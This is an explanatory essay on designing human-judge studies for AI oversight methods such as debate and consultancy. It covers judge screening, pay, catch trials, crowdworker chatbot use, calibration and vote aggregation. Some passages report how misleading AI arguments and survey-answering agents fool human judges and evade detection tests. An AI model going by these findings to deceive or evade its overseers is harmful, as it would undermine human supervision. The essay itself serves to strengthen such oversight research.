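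Their judges worked in three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and excerpts selected by a writer, and with the story, excerpts and arguments. Among workers who did at least ten tasks in each condition, accuracy with the story alone had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy in the excerpts condition and 0.43 with accuracy in the arguments condition. The correlation between the two conditions with excerpts was only 0.15. If results on such similar tasks predict each other this weakly, a reading test with no arguments or time pressure seems likely to predict even less.

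I think these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the scores are noisy. If a worker with a true accuracy of 70% does ten tasks, their score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. That could easily be larger than the real differences between workers, and then even two conditions that required exactly the same skill would show a low correlation. The workers had also all passed the same entry test, so the pool contained few very poor readers, and a narrower range of ability lowers correlations further. Parrish and colleagues read the results as evidence that some people are consistently better at the task. The safest conclusion is that ten or so questions per condition are too few to identify those people.

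Evidence from technical work also shows a weak link between test scores and performance. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) describes an experiment in which workers took a qualification test and then looked for faults in computer code. Workers with higher scores tended to give more correct answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.13. Scores still predicted performance better than profession did, and two groups selected by score would have found all the faults, either together or separately. But the researchers identified these groups after the experiment, so the same cut-off might not work in another study.

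Selecting people by test scores has also given disappointing results in a perceptual task. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* used standard face-recognition tests to choose people for a realistic identification task. Scores on the different tests correlated with each other and stayed fairly stable over a week, so the tests did measure something real. But the people selected were only modestly more accurate than an unselected group.

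One explanation is that entry tests mostly detect whether someone is making an effort. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, using photographs of cattle on farms. In an easy task, MTurk workers said whether a fetal membrane was visible behind a cow. In a hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, sorted the picture into one of four categories. Each task had its own entry test, and the researchers tried both tests with both tasks.

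The workers who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks. If the tests measured task-specific skills, the workers who had passed each task's own test should have done best on that task.

| Workers | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No entry test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters, no entry test | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

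Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may partly measure general qualities such as diligence. General ability would explain the results equally well, and each screened group had only 16 to 26 workers, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. The Masters' results are evidence against diligence being the whole explanation. Masters passed attention checks at a very high rate in Shimoni and Axelrod's questionnaire study, but here they did worse on the hard task than unscreened workers.

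For studies of long stories, this evidence supports using an entry test to remove people who don't read, but not assuming that everyone who passes is a skilled judge. To find skilled judges, researchers would do better to test candidates on the judging task itself, with enough questions to tell them apart.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

Testing people on the judging task normally requires an answer key, which supervisors of a more capable system may not have. Khan and colleagues instead used agreement to choose their 21 judges. When they later looked up the correct answers, they found that ranking the workers by accuracy gave very similar results.

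There is a simple mathematical reason why this can work. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that a worker is right with probability *p*, and that another worker, whose errors are independent, is right with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1).

If a typical colleague is right more than half the time, more accurate workers agree with their colleagues more often. When the colleague is right 75% of the time, a worker who is right 90% of the time agrees with them 70% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time agrees 55% of the time. If the colleague is right exactly half the time, agreement is unrelated to the worker's accuracy. If the colleague is right less than half the time, more accurate workers agree less often. When the colleague is right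 40% of the time, the more accurate worker agrees 42% of the time and the less accurate one 48%.

Even if workers' average accuracy is above one half, agreement with the consensus can be a poor measure of accuracy when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in a filtering week like Khan's, with 24 questions, misleading arguments fool most of the group on four questions and the consensus is right on the other 20. One worker gets 17 of those 20 right and isn't fooled on the other four, so they answer 21 questions correctly but agree with the consensus on only 17. A second worker also gets 17 of the 20 right but is fooled on all four, so they answer 17 correctly and agree with the consensus on 21. Under a rule based on agreement, the second worker would rank higher, and the first might be dismissed.

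A more general formula appears in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019), which proposes estimating workers' competence from how far their answers are, on average, from everyone else's. Under certain assumptions, a worker's expected distance from the others is

*f* + *μ* − 2⟨*b*, *B*⟩,

where *f* is the worker's own level of error, *μ* is the average level in the population, *b* is the worker's bias, and *B* is the average bias. The last term measures how far the worker's bias points in the same direction as everyone else's. If the population has no common bias, this term is zero and the distance ranks workers correctly. If it does have one, workers who share it seem more competent than they are.

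The formula also assumes that workers are equally likely to err whichever answer is true. This assumption fails on a yes-or-no question if workers accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. That could easily happen in consultancy, where a judge who hears only one side may tend to believe it.

Khan's check was reassuring partly because the consensus must usually have been right. With two answers to choose from, a worker's accuracy and agreement with the consensus can differ only on questions that the consensus got wrong. If it got two of the 24 questions wrong, the two scores could differ by at most about eight percentage points for any worker, and the rankings would almost certainly be similar. The questions were unusually clear, which made a shared misunderstanding less likely. Khan's software also generated a new transcript for each judge, so no single persuasive falsehood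 could mislead the whole group.

A researcher without an answer key can't repeat this check, so they can't tell whether the consensus is mostly right. Asking workers how sure they are does not solve the problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people's confidence depended on how many others gave the same answer rather than on whether it was correct. When most participants were wrong, using the more confident person's answer from each pair gave worse decisions than relying on the better individual.

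Researchers can use easy questions with known answers to check that workers who agree with each other also tend to be accurate, but this won't reveal errors that appear only on hard questions. They can also read the explanations of workers who often disagree with the group before dismissing them, and keep those who point to evidence the others missed.

### Whom the results describe

By the time a study begins, its judges may be a small fraction of the people who applied.

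| Procedure | Took the first test | Passed everything | Supplied judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, main pool | 400 | 249 | 194 |
| Parrish and colleagues, pilot pool | 140 | 57 | 55 |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 12 | 8 |

These pass rates do not show which test was hardest. The figures for Khan's workers leave out people Pareto had already rejected. A rule that removes the bottom quarter removes about the same number of people whether the group is excellent or poor, so passing shows only that a worker agreed with the others more than some colleagues did.

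Screening selects partly for the time and patience to do long, repetitive work, not just for ability. In Parrish's main pool, 55 people passed the test but never judged. In Zhang's procedure, seven of the 26 workers who passed the first test did not start the endurance task, and another seven quit before the end.

Screening does not make the comparison unfair if the same judges work with and without an expert's help, but the result applies only to people who would pass the entry test. The benefit for people who failed could be larger or smaller. A weaker reader has more to gain from a well-chosen quotation, but may also be easier to mislead with a bad argument. Researchers could check this by giving the task to a random sample of those who failed and reporting their results separately.

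Selecting judges by agreement also removes the people most likely to dissent. The remaining judges will agree with each other more than the original group did, so their agreement is not evidence that their answers are reliable. They may also be more likely to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer people to correct an error when a researcher combines their answers.

Screening can also undermine the purpose of a study that uses technical questions. Sandwiching needs participants who do not know the subject, but a demanding test tends to admit well-educated people, some of whom will know it, though this hardly matters if the subject is obscure science fiction. In a study of programming or physics, a researcher could use questions like Danilova's to find and exclude people with the skill, but anyone who wants the work can fail such a test on purpose. A better check is to have the judges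 answer some of the study's questions without help and pay them for correct answers, so that they lose money by pretending not to know.

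## Pay, attention checks and chatbot use during the study

An entry test shows that a worker could read carefully on one occasion, when a good score gave access to more work. During the study, the same worker may judge dozens of questions for a few cents each, and can save time by guessing or asking a chatbot. Researchers use catch trials to detect guessing and try to discourage it through pay, but neither method does much to prevent chatbot use.

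### Catch trials

Parrish and colleagues made most of their catch trials by taking an argument or excerpts from another question about the same story and placing them under the wrong answer. In the question about Si Pond's humbleness, for example, the option about the banquet could have come with excerpts about the layout of his spacecraft. A judge who reads both sides should notice that one has nothing to do with the question.

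Judges who saw only the story had no arguments to compare, so their catch trials were questions that a worker could answer within a minute by skimming the story or searching in the browser for a phrase quoted in the question.

About one task in ten was a catch trial. Parrish and colleagues barred workers from further tasks if their accuracy on catch trials was below 60% once they had done at least five in one condition. They barred 12 of the 194 judges (6.2%). Among workers who did at least five catch trials, median accuracy on these trials was 88.9%, so most of them were clearly reading.

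However, the rule is weak against guessing. A worker can stay in the study with three correct answers in five catch trials, and someone choosing at random between two options gets at least three right half the time. Because the checks continued, a guesser's chance of still being in the study falls to 34% after six catch trials and 19% after ten, but by then the guesser has done about 100 tasks. The lenient rule does rarely exclude honest workers. A judge who gets 88.9% of catch trials right has about a 1% chance of failing at the fifth. If the rule required four correct answers out of five, 19% of guessers would pass, but 10% of these good judges would fail.

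Many workers probably never did enough catch trials for the rule to apply. The released data cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three workers in each of three conditions. That averages about 68 tasks per worker, or 23 per condition, of which two or three were catch trials. The true averages were somewhat higher because the researchers did not release the questions about some stories. Even so, a worker needed about 50 tasks in one condition to see five catch trials. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged this delay but argued that it did little harm, because few workers failed and combining several judges' answers limits the effect of a careless one.

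A judge can also pass every catch trial and still miss a lot, because noticing an irrelevant argument is much easier than weighing two relevant ones. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, even though these judges were university employees who knew the researchers.

### Why guessing can pay

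Parrish and colleagues paid judges $0.15 per task and another $0.40 for each correct answer. They hoped that low base pay and a generous bonus would discourage guessing. A guesser can expect $0.15 + 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.35 per task, while a judge who is right 65% of the time can expect $0.41. The careful judge earns 17% more per task, but less per hour if each task takes more than 17% longer than guessing.

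| Worker | Time per task | Expected pay per task | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time | 90 seconds | $0.41 | $16.40 |
| Always right | 90 seconds | $0.55 | $22.00 |
| Guessing | 60 seconds | $0.35 | $21.00 |
| Guessing | 30 seconds | $0.35 | $42.00 |
| Guessing | 10 seconds | $0.35 | $126.00 |

A larger bonus would not solve this problem. Suppose that base pay is *w*, the bonus is *b*, and a careful judge has accuracy *a* and takes time *T*. A guesser who takes time *t* earns more per hour whenever

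*t*/*T* < (*w* + *b*/2) / (*w* + *ab*).

Even with no base pay, the right-hand side is 1/(2*a*), which is 77% when the careful judge is right 65% of the time. Workers who guess therefore still earn more per hour if guessing cuts their working time by more than 23%.

The main limit on guessing is the supply of tasks. A worker who guesses on 68 tasks earns $23.80 and then has to find other work, while a careful judge earns $27.88 for the same tasks. If guessing takes 10 seconds per task, the careful judge works an extra hour and a half for $4.08, or $2.70 an hour. That is poor pay for anyone with other work available, but it may be enough for someone without it.

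Guessers also risk losing access to future tasks, and some workers want to be right. Most of the judges do not seem to have rushed. After starting the 90-second timer, they took a median of 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the condition. But workers with longer average times were not more accurate, so workers who wanted to maximise their bonus had little reason to slow down.

One alternative is to pay the bonus for a good score on a whole batch of questions. A guesser has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right, compared with 42% for a careful judge with 65% accuracy, so a bonus for reaching that score would be worth about seven times as much to the careful judge. But most careful judges would miss the bonus on any given batch, so the base pay would have to be fair without it.

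### Hourly pay

Judges who earn an hourly wage gain nothing by rushing. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour, and Michael and colleagues also paid by the hour, whatever the judge's score. But hourly workers may go slowly or stop concentrating, which is hard to detect when a task involves long periods of reading. Hourly pay is also expensive. Khan's judges spent more than 1,000 hours on the study, so their wages alone came to more than $35,000. At Parrish's rates, that would pay for about 85,000 short judgements.

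Researchers who pay by the hour need another way to reward accuracy. Michael and colleagues ranked judges on a leaderboard and asked them to maximise their average score, with a small amount deducted for each extra round of debate. Some judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates judged incorrectly, the judge had decided after one round, before the debaters could reply to each other. The researchers suggested a stronger incentive to be correct as one remedy.

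Six of the 19 participants in that study were on the research team, so they knew what the study was testing and had reasons to try hard that hired workers would not have.

None of these studies compared pay schemes on similar workers, so they can't show which scheme produces the most accurate judges. For real supervision, hourly pay has one practical advantage over bonuses for correct answers, because it can be used even when nobody knows which answer is correct.

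### Feedback after each answer

Parrish and colleagues gave their judges feedback to help them improve and keep them interested. Judges improved by four points with practice, and the improvement was similar in all three conditions, including the two without arguments. This suggests that they were not mainly learning how to weigh opposing arguments. They may have become familiar with the format or found a moderately effective strategy, such as choosing better words to search for in the story.

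Feedback may also have taught some judges to ignore the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had either never used the arguments or stopped using them because they were too misleading. Ignoring them is reasonable when one of the two arguments always defends a false answer, and these workers were no less accurate than the others. But their answers provide no evidence about whether reading the arguments helps, which makes the experiment less informative.

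Judges can also learn habits that are useful only for a particular dataset. Michael and colleagues asked judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, even if the question was ambiguous or contained a mistake. They also explained to judges how the questions were written. After enough feedback, a judge could learn what these writers usually meant, which would raise the judge's score without making them better at recognising false answers elsewhere. Michael and colleagues still gave feedback because they wanted judges to become as effective as possible over a limited number of debates.

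Practice can also bias a comparison between methods. To avoid this, Parrish and colleagues rotated workers through the three conditions in a balanced order. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, so some judges had months of experience before their first consultancy. If skills learned in debates carry over to consultancy, this would make debate's advantage look smaller than it is.

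### Early evidence of chatbot use

An attention check meant for people may be easy for a language model. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers evaluating summaries spent almost £800 on crowdworkers and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed, but so did two of the language models the researchers tested, Gemma3 and o3-mini. Such a check can increase the share of chatbot answers in the data. If 24% of unaided workers pass, and one worker in ten submits answers from a model that always passes, the model's share of the answers rises from 10% before the check to 32% afterwards.

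*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) contains the best-known early estimate of chatbot use. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise an abstract from a medical journal in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers. To detect machine-written text, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an earlier study and summaries the researchers generated with ChatGPT. They also recorded when workers pasted text.

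The classifier labelled 21 summaries, or 46%, as more likely than not to be machine-written. When Veselovsky and colleagues required a predicted probability of 98%, the number fell to 15, or 33%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the two thresholds. The 95% confidence intervals are wider because there were so few summaries, running from 20% to 45% for the stricter threshold and from 31% to 61% for the looser one. The pasting data support the classifier, since it labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human-written.

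These figures do not measure how many workers used chatbots for other tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarisation partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, and they said it was unclear whether the result would apply elsewhere. Even so, TechSpot (2026) reported that 46% of workers were using AI to complete the platform's tasks.

The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were machine-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then tested ways to prevent this on another 720 workers. Without any measures, the estimate was 27.6%. Asking workers not to use language models reduced it to 24.0%, and also disabling copying and pasting reduced it to 15.8%. Showing the text as an image instead worked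 equally well.

Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was much less useful. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, because they had finished implausibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it.

### Agents that complete the whole task

By 2025, the concern had shifted to AI agents that can complete a study without the worker. Westwood built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, *PNAS*, 2025). It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Passing such checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a person is answering, though the result does not show how often workers use agents.

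In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat. An agent that can complete one survey would still have to open a convincing account on a platform such as Prolific and use it repeatedly without detection. They also object that others can't check Westwood's result because he did not release his code. *PNAS* rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The distinction they draw is still important, because a worker who asks a chatbot for help is much harder for a platform to identify than an account run entirely by software.

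In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents but almost no people, including checks for unusual typing patterns, instructions that only software could read, and questions that are easy for a model but very hard for a person. All the commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people.

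On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one test, which was not significantly more than among the people tested in person. The rate was 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 41.0% on MTurk. Some of the people who failed may have pasted text or looked up answers, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may also miss people who get help from a chatbot and enter the answers themselves. The low rate on Prolific is therefore good evidence against widespread use of agents there, but not against chatbot use in general.

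They also had an expert design an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It was never detected, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while participants earned $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues conclude that such an agent would be too slow and expensive to make money. This argument is weaker for well-paid judging work, because 22.5 minutes at $35 an hour pays $13.13, which is more than the agent cost to run. An agent built for a survey might not handle a long debate, and vetting makes fraud harder, but higher pay gives workers more reason to try.

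In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Leib Litman reports that apparent bots often turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. He also found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs. Because a qualification belonged to an account, someone who bought an account that had passed an entry test could judge answers without taking the test.

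### How chatbot use distorts oversight studies

In most online research, a worker who uses a chatbot submits an answer that isn't their own. In an oversight study, this also undermines the experimental design, because the judge is supposed to be unable to settle the question without the help being tested. If the judge submits a chatbot's verdict, the researchers are measuring whether one model can judge another, but reporting the result as evidence about people.

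Chatbot answers submitted by workers shrink the measured benefit of help, as careless answers do, but they also make the judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose that judges are right 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with an expert's help, but that 20% of workers in both conditions submit the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time. Measured accuracy would be 67% without help and 83% with it, a benefit of 16 points instead of 20. In general, if a share *c* of workers submit chatbot answers that are equally accurate in both conditions, the measured benefit is (1 − *c*) times the real one.

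Unequal chatbot use can make help appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. If honest judges are right 60% of the time with or without help, but 20% of workers use the same model only in the condition with help, the study will show an improvement of seven percentage points. Chatbot use could differ in this way if written arguments are easier to paste into a chatbot than a long story in a scrolling window.

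Time limits and hidden texts offer less protection now that judges can use chatbots. A judge with 90 seconds and a story on the screen may be able to paste it into a chatbot and get an answer in time. If researchers hide the story, the judge may still be able to ask a chatbot about it, because the QuALITY stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had been trained on them. Parrish and colleagues published their study before ChatGPT existed, so this problem should not affect their results, but it would affect anyone who repeats the study today.

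A model can influence workers even when they don't copy its answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels toward the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate the model, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. An oversight study could be circular in the same way if its judges consult the kind of model they are supposed to supervise.

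The form of the help also affects how much people rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts with AI assistance. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A judge who asks a chatbot which answer is correct will usually get a verdict and an explanation, so they are likely to get the less helpful form.

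Ordinary quality checks may favour workers who use chatbots. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that their classifier labelled as machine-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords, compared with 31.2% for those labelled as human. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders more consistently than 165 crowdworkers did, even though the researchers had disabled copy and paste for the workers. Removing the least accurate judges would therefore tend to keep those who relay a good model's answers. Selecting judges by their agreement with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, could have the same effect, because workers who use the same model will often give the same answer.

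### Detecting chatbot use in judging tasks

Text classifiers are of little use for detecting chatbot use when a worker only chooses between two options. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the choices. The researcher first gets an easily obtained signal of what a language model would answer, then measures how strongly workers' answers agree beyond what this signal predicts. Suppose the model chooses the first answer on 20 questions. A worker who copies it will choose the first answer on all 20, which adds no information to the model's answers. Two honest workers may both choose the second answer on some of the same questions, which suggests that they are responding to something in the evidence.

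The method would be difficult to use in a small judging study. If each worker answers only a few dozen questions and the model is usually right, there will be few disagreements to analyse. A careful judge who reaches the same conclusions as the model could look like someone who copied it. The researchers tested the method on two datasets of subjective labels, where people have more reason to disagree than about what happened in a story.

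Requiring a short explanation with each verdict gives researchers more evidence of possible chatbot use, including typing patterns. This evidence is not conclusive, because a worker can retype a chatbot's answer by hand. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that disabling copy and paste makes chatbots less convenient but removes one of the clearest signs that someone has used one.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a range of countermeasures and finds weaknesses in all of them. In the paper's pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers also seemed machine-written, though trying to copy or paste does not prove chatbot use. Images and videos no longer stop models that can process them, and more advanced agents may recognise hidden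 instructions as traps. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the strongest form of verification, but these take much more of the researchers' time.

Supervision may still be worthwhile in judging studies. Researchers can supervise about 20 judges by video or in a laboratory, but not a pool of 194 anonymous workers. If they need the larger pool, they could supervise a random sample of workers and compare that sample's accuracy with the rest of the pool's. If the unsupervised workers did much better on the same questions, particularly without expert help, chatbot use would be one likely explanation.

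## Stated confidence and combining several judges

Many researchers ask judges for a probability as well as a choice, because a judge who has found decisive evidence and a judge who is guessing may choose the same answer. The researchers can then set doubtful verdicts aside, or give confident ones more weight when several judges answer the same question. Michael and colleagues had another reason to ask for probabilities. They hoped that a judge faced with a debate too complicated to resolve would report serious doubt instead of confidently accepting a wrong answer.

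All of these uses depend on calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 70% of the questions they answer with 70% confidence.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the bar is the correct answer to the question about Si Pond's humbleness, and the researcher pays a bonus in proportion to the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58 of the full bonus on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. Judges therefore earn more on average by claiming to be certain of whichever answer they think is more likely.

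A proper scoring rule gives judges the highest expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between 100% and the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% gets 0.25. Subtracting the squared error from 1 turns it into a reward. A judge who is 70% sure of an answer expects 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79 by reporting 70%, but only 0.70 by reporting 100%.

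In general, a judge who believes *q* and reports *r* expects a score of

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

The last term is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only if *r* equals *q*.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues used base 2, so a judge scores 0 for being certain and right, −1 for giving the correct answer 50%, and −4.3 for giving it only 5%. They prove that this rule is also proper. The expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judge's belief and the report, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

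| Report by a judge who believes 70% | Score equal to the probability (not proper) | 1 minus squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.73 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In the study by Michael and colleagues, an on-screen chart showed judges the score their current probabilities would earn if each answer were correct. Each extra round reduced the score by 0.05 regardless of the reported probability, so judges still maximized their expected score by reporting their true confidence. At 90% confidence, another round was worth the deduction if the judge expected it to raise their confidence by about two percentage points.

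The incentive to report honest probabilities was weaker in practice than in theory, for two reasons. A judge who cares only about coming first on a leaderboard may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping for luck. The researchers also scored only the final probabilities. Debaters could see the probabilities a judge reported in earlier rounds, and the judge could distort those to make a debater work harder without losing points.

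The results show how much confident mistakes can lower a judge's score. A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies with people. Deductions for extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges chose the right answer in 74% of these consultancies. A judge who was right that often and always reported 74% would have averaged −0.83 before deductions, so many judges must have been very confident when they were wrong.

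### Judges who misread the score

Khan and colleagues started with a quadratic score, based on squared error. During the training week, workers saw their overall score along with the correct answers. Many found the score confusing and came to believe they should report maximum confidence on every question.

This misunderstanding is easy to explain, because a judge who believes 70% but reports 95% earns a higher score than an honest report would whenever the judge is right, which is seven times out of ten. The larger losses on the other three questions outweigh those gains, but a worker has to think about averages to see this. The easy practice questions may also have encouraged the mistake. If a worker is right about 95% of the time on easy questions, reporting 95% on all of them is close to the best strategy.

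After the filtering week, Khan and colleagues removed the score and instead told the remaining judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. They also had every judge complete a calibration training game from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The game took one to two hours, and judges earned their usual hourly wage for it.

Judges divided 100% between the two answers in steps of five percentage points. They could not choose 50%, so even a judge with no idea had to give one answer at least 55%. They also could not go above 95%, so a judge who was almost certain had to understate their confidence.

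The study doesn't show how much the game helped, because every judge played it. Once the score was removed, judges had no reward for honest reporting, since they were paid by the hour regardless and received no feedback after training. Still, a proper scoring rule only encourages honesty if people understand it, or at least trust the researcher who tells them that honest reports score best on average.

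### How well confidence matched accuracy

Michael and colleagues measured calibration by sorting verdicts by the judge's stated confidence into groups ten percentage points wide, then comparing the confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. It was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with people. When GPT-4 did the arguing, it was 0.16 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy.

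These figures partly reflect chance. Even perfectly calibrated judges would have shown an error of about 0.06 if they had spread the 154 verdicts in human debates evenly over five groups. The difference between debate and consultancy is therefore only suggestive.

In all four settings, judges who reported 90% confidence or more were overconfident. In human debates, those who reported at least 95% were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates but overconfident in human consultancies, perhaps because a judge who hears only one side underestimates how much that side has left out.

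Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident in debates. When the judges could not ask questions, 88% of their verdicts were correct. They gave a confidence of at least 75% to 65% of these verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. About 77% of the remaining verdicts must therefore also have been correct, although the judges had given them a confidence of at most 70%. Low confidence still helped identify likely mistakes, because the low-confidence verdicts were wrong about four times as often as the others.

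Several differences between the two studies may explain why they disagree about very confident judges. The 95% cap made overconfidence harder to express in Khan's study, and the calibration game may have made judges more cautious. Khan's study also used language models as debaters, whereas the other study used humans, who may have been better at making a false answer convincing.

Khan and colleagues also report lower Brier scores for debate than for consultancy. They interpret this as better calibration, but judges also get lower Brier scores by being right more often. A judge who says 90% and is right 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.09, while one who says 70% and is right 70% of the time has 0.21, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Judges were more accurate in debate, which would have lowered their Brier scores even if their calibration had been the same. The comparison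 of stated confidence with accuracy is better evidence of calibration.

Judges who are well calibrated on stories may not stay so when an argument is designed to exploit their biases. In an experiment with such arguments, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found no meaningful relationship between confidence and accuracy, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

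### What a majority vote adds

Combining several judges' answers can correct mistakes that no individual judge would notice. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. The probability of this is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). With five such judges, it is right 84% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

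| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 88% | 96% | 99% |

Judges' errors are rarely independent, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that judges are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is very tempting. Their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of three is right 74% of the time, compared with 78% if their errors were independent. No number of extra judges can raise this above 75%, because adding judges corrects individual slips but not shared mistakes.

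Training on human ratings could make this worse, because it favours arguments that persuade most raters, and a majority vote cannot correct those.

### Weighting by confidence

A simple vote counts a hesitant judge as much as a certain one. Suppose one judge is 95% confident that the first answer is better, while two others prefer the second with 60% and 55% confidence. The second answer wins the vote by two to one. Adding up the judges' probabilities reverses the result, because the first answer gets 95 + 40 + 45 = 180 and the second gets 5 + 60 + 55 = 120.

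Probability theory gives the exact weights if the judges are well calibrated, their evidence is independent, and both answers were equally likely at the start. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 for the first answer. The other two judges give odds of 1.5 to 1 and 1.22 to 1 against it. Dividing 19 by 1.5 and then by 1.22 gives combined odds of about 10 to 1 for the first answer, or a probability of 91%.

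This calculation is very sensitive to overconfidence. If a judge who says 95% is right only 88% of the time, as in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the odds from that judge fall to 7.3 to 1 and the combined probability falls to 80%. Researchers can correct for this if they have enough questions with known answers to measure how overconfident judges are. But if the judges have all seen the same misleading quotation, their evidence is not independent, and multiplying their odds counts the same mistake several times.

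Khan and colleagues tried four ways to combine verdicts on the same question. One used the answer of the most confident judge, and another took the majority answer, breaking ties at random. The other two added up the judges' confidence in each answer, either directly or after squaring it to give very confident judges more influence. Each question had four to eight verdicts per format, and the researchers averaged the results over every possible group of judges of a given size.

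All four methods improved accuracy in every format. The two that added up confidence did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The test had only 47 questions, so at 98% the combined judges got about one wrong, and at 95% only one or two more. The gain is still close to what the formula predicts for independent judges who are 88% accurate.

One likely reason is that each judge read a separately generated debate. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates judged incorrectly, the debater defending the correct answer chose poor quotations. A second debate gives that debater another chance to choose better ones, so judges who read separate debates are less likely to make the same mistake. The unusually clear questions probably helped too.

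Khan and colleagues do not establish how much of the gain came from combining different judges and how much from combining different debates. Researchers could test this by having some groups read the same transcript and other groups read separate ones. A related test with a language model as judge suggests that rereading alone has limited value. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates several times, taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points, but adding more verdicts did not raise it further. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

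Language models can easily produce a separate debate transcript for each judge. When people do the arguing, each new debate takes hours of work, so a researcher may have to show several judges the same one and should then expect a smaller gain from combining their judgments.
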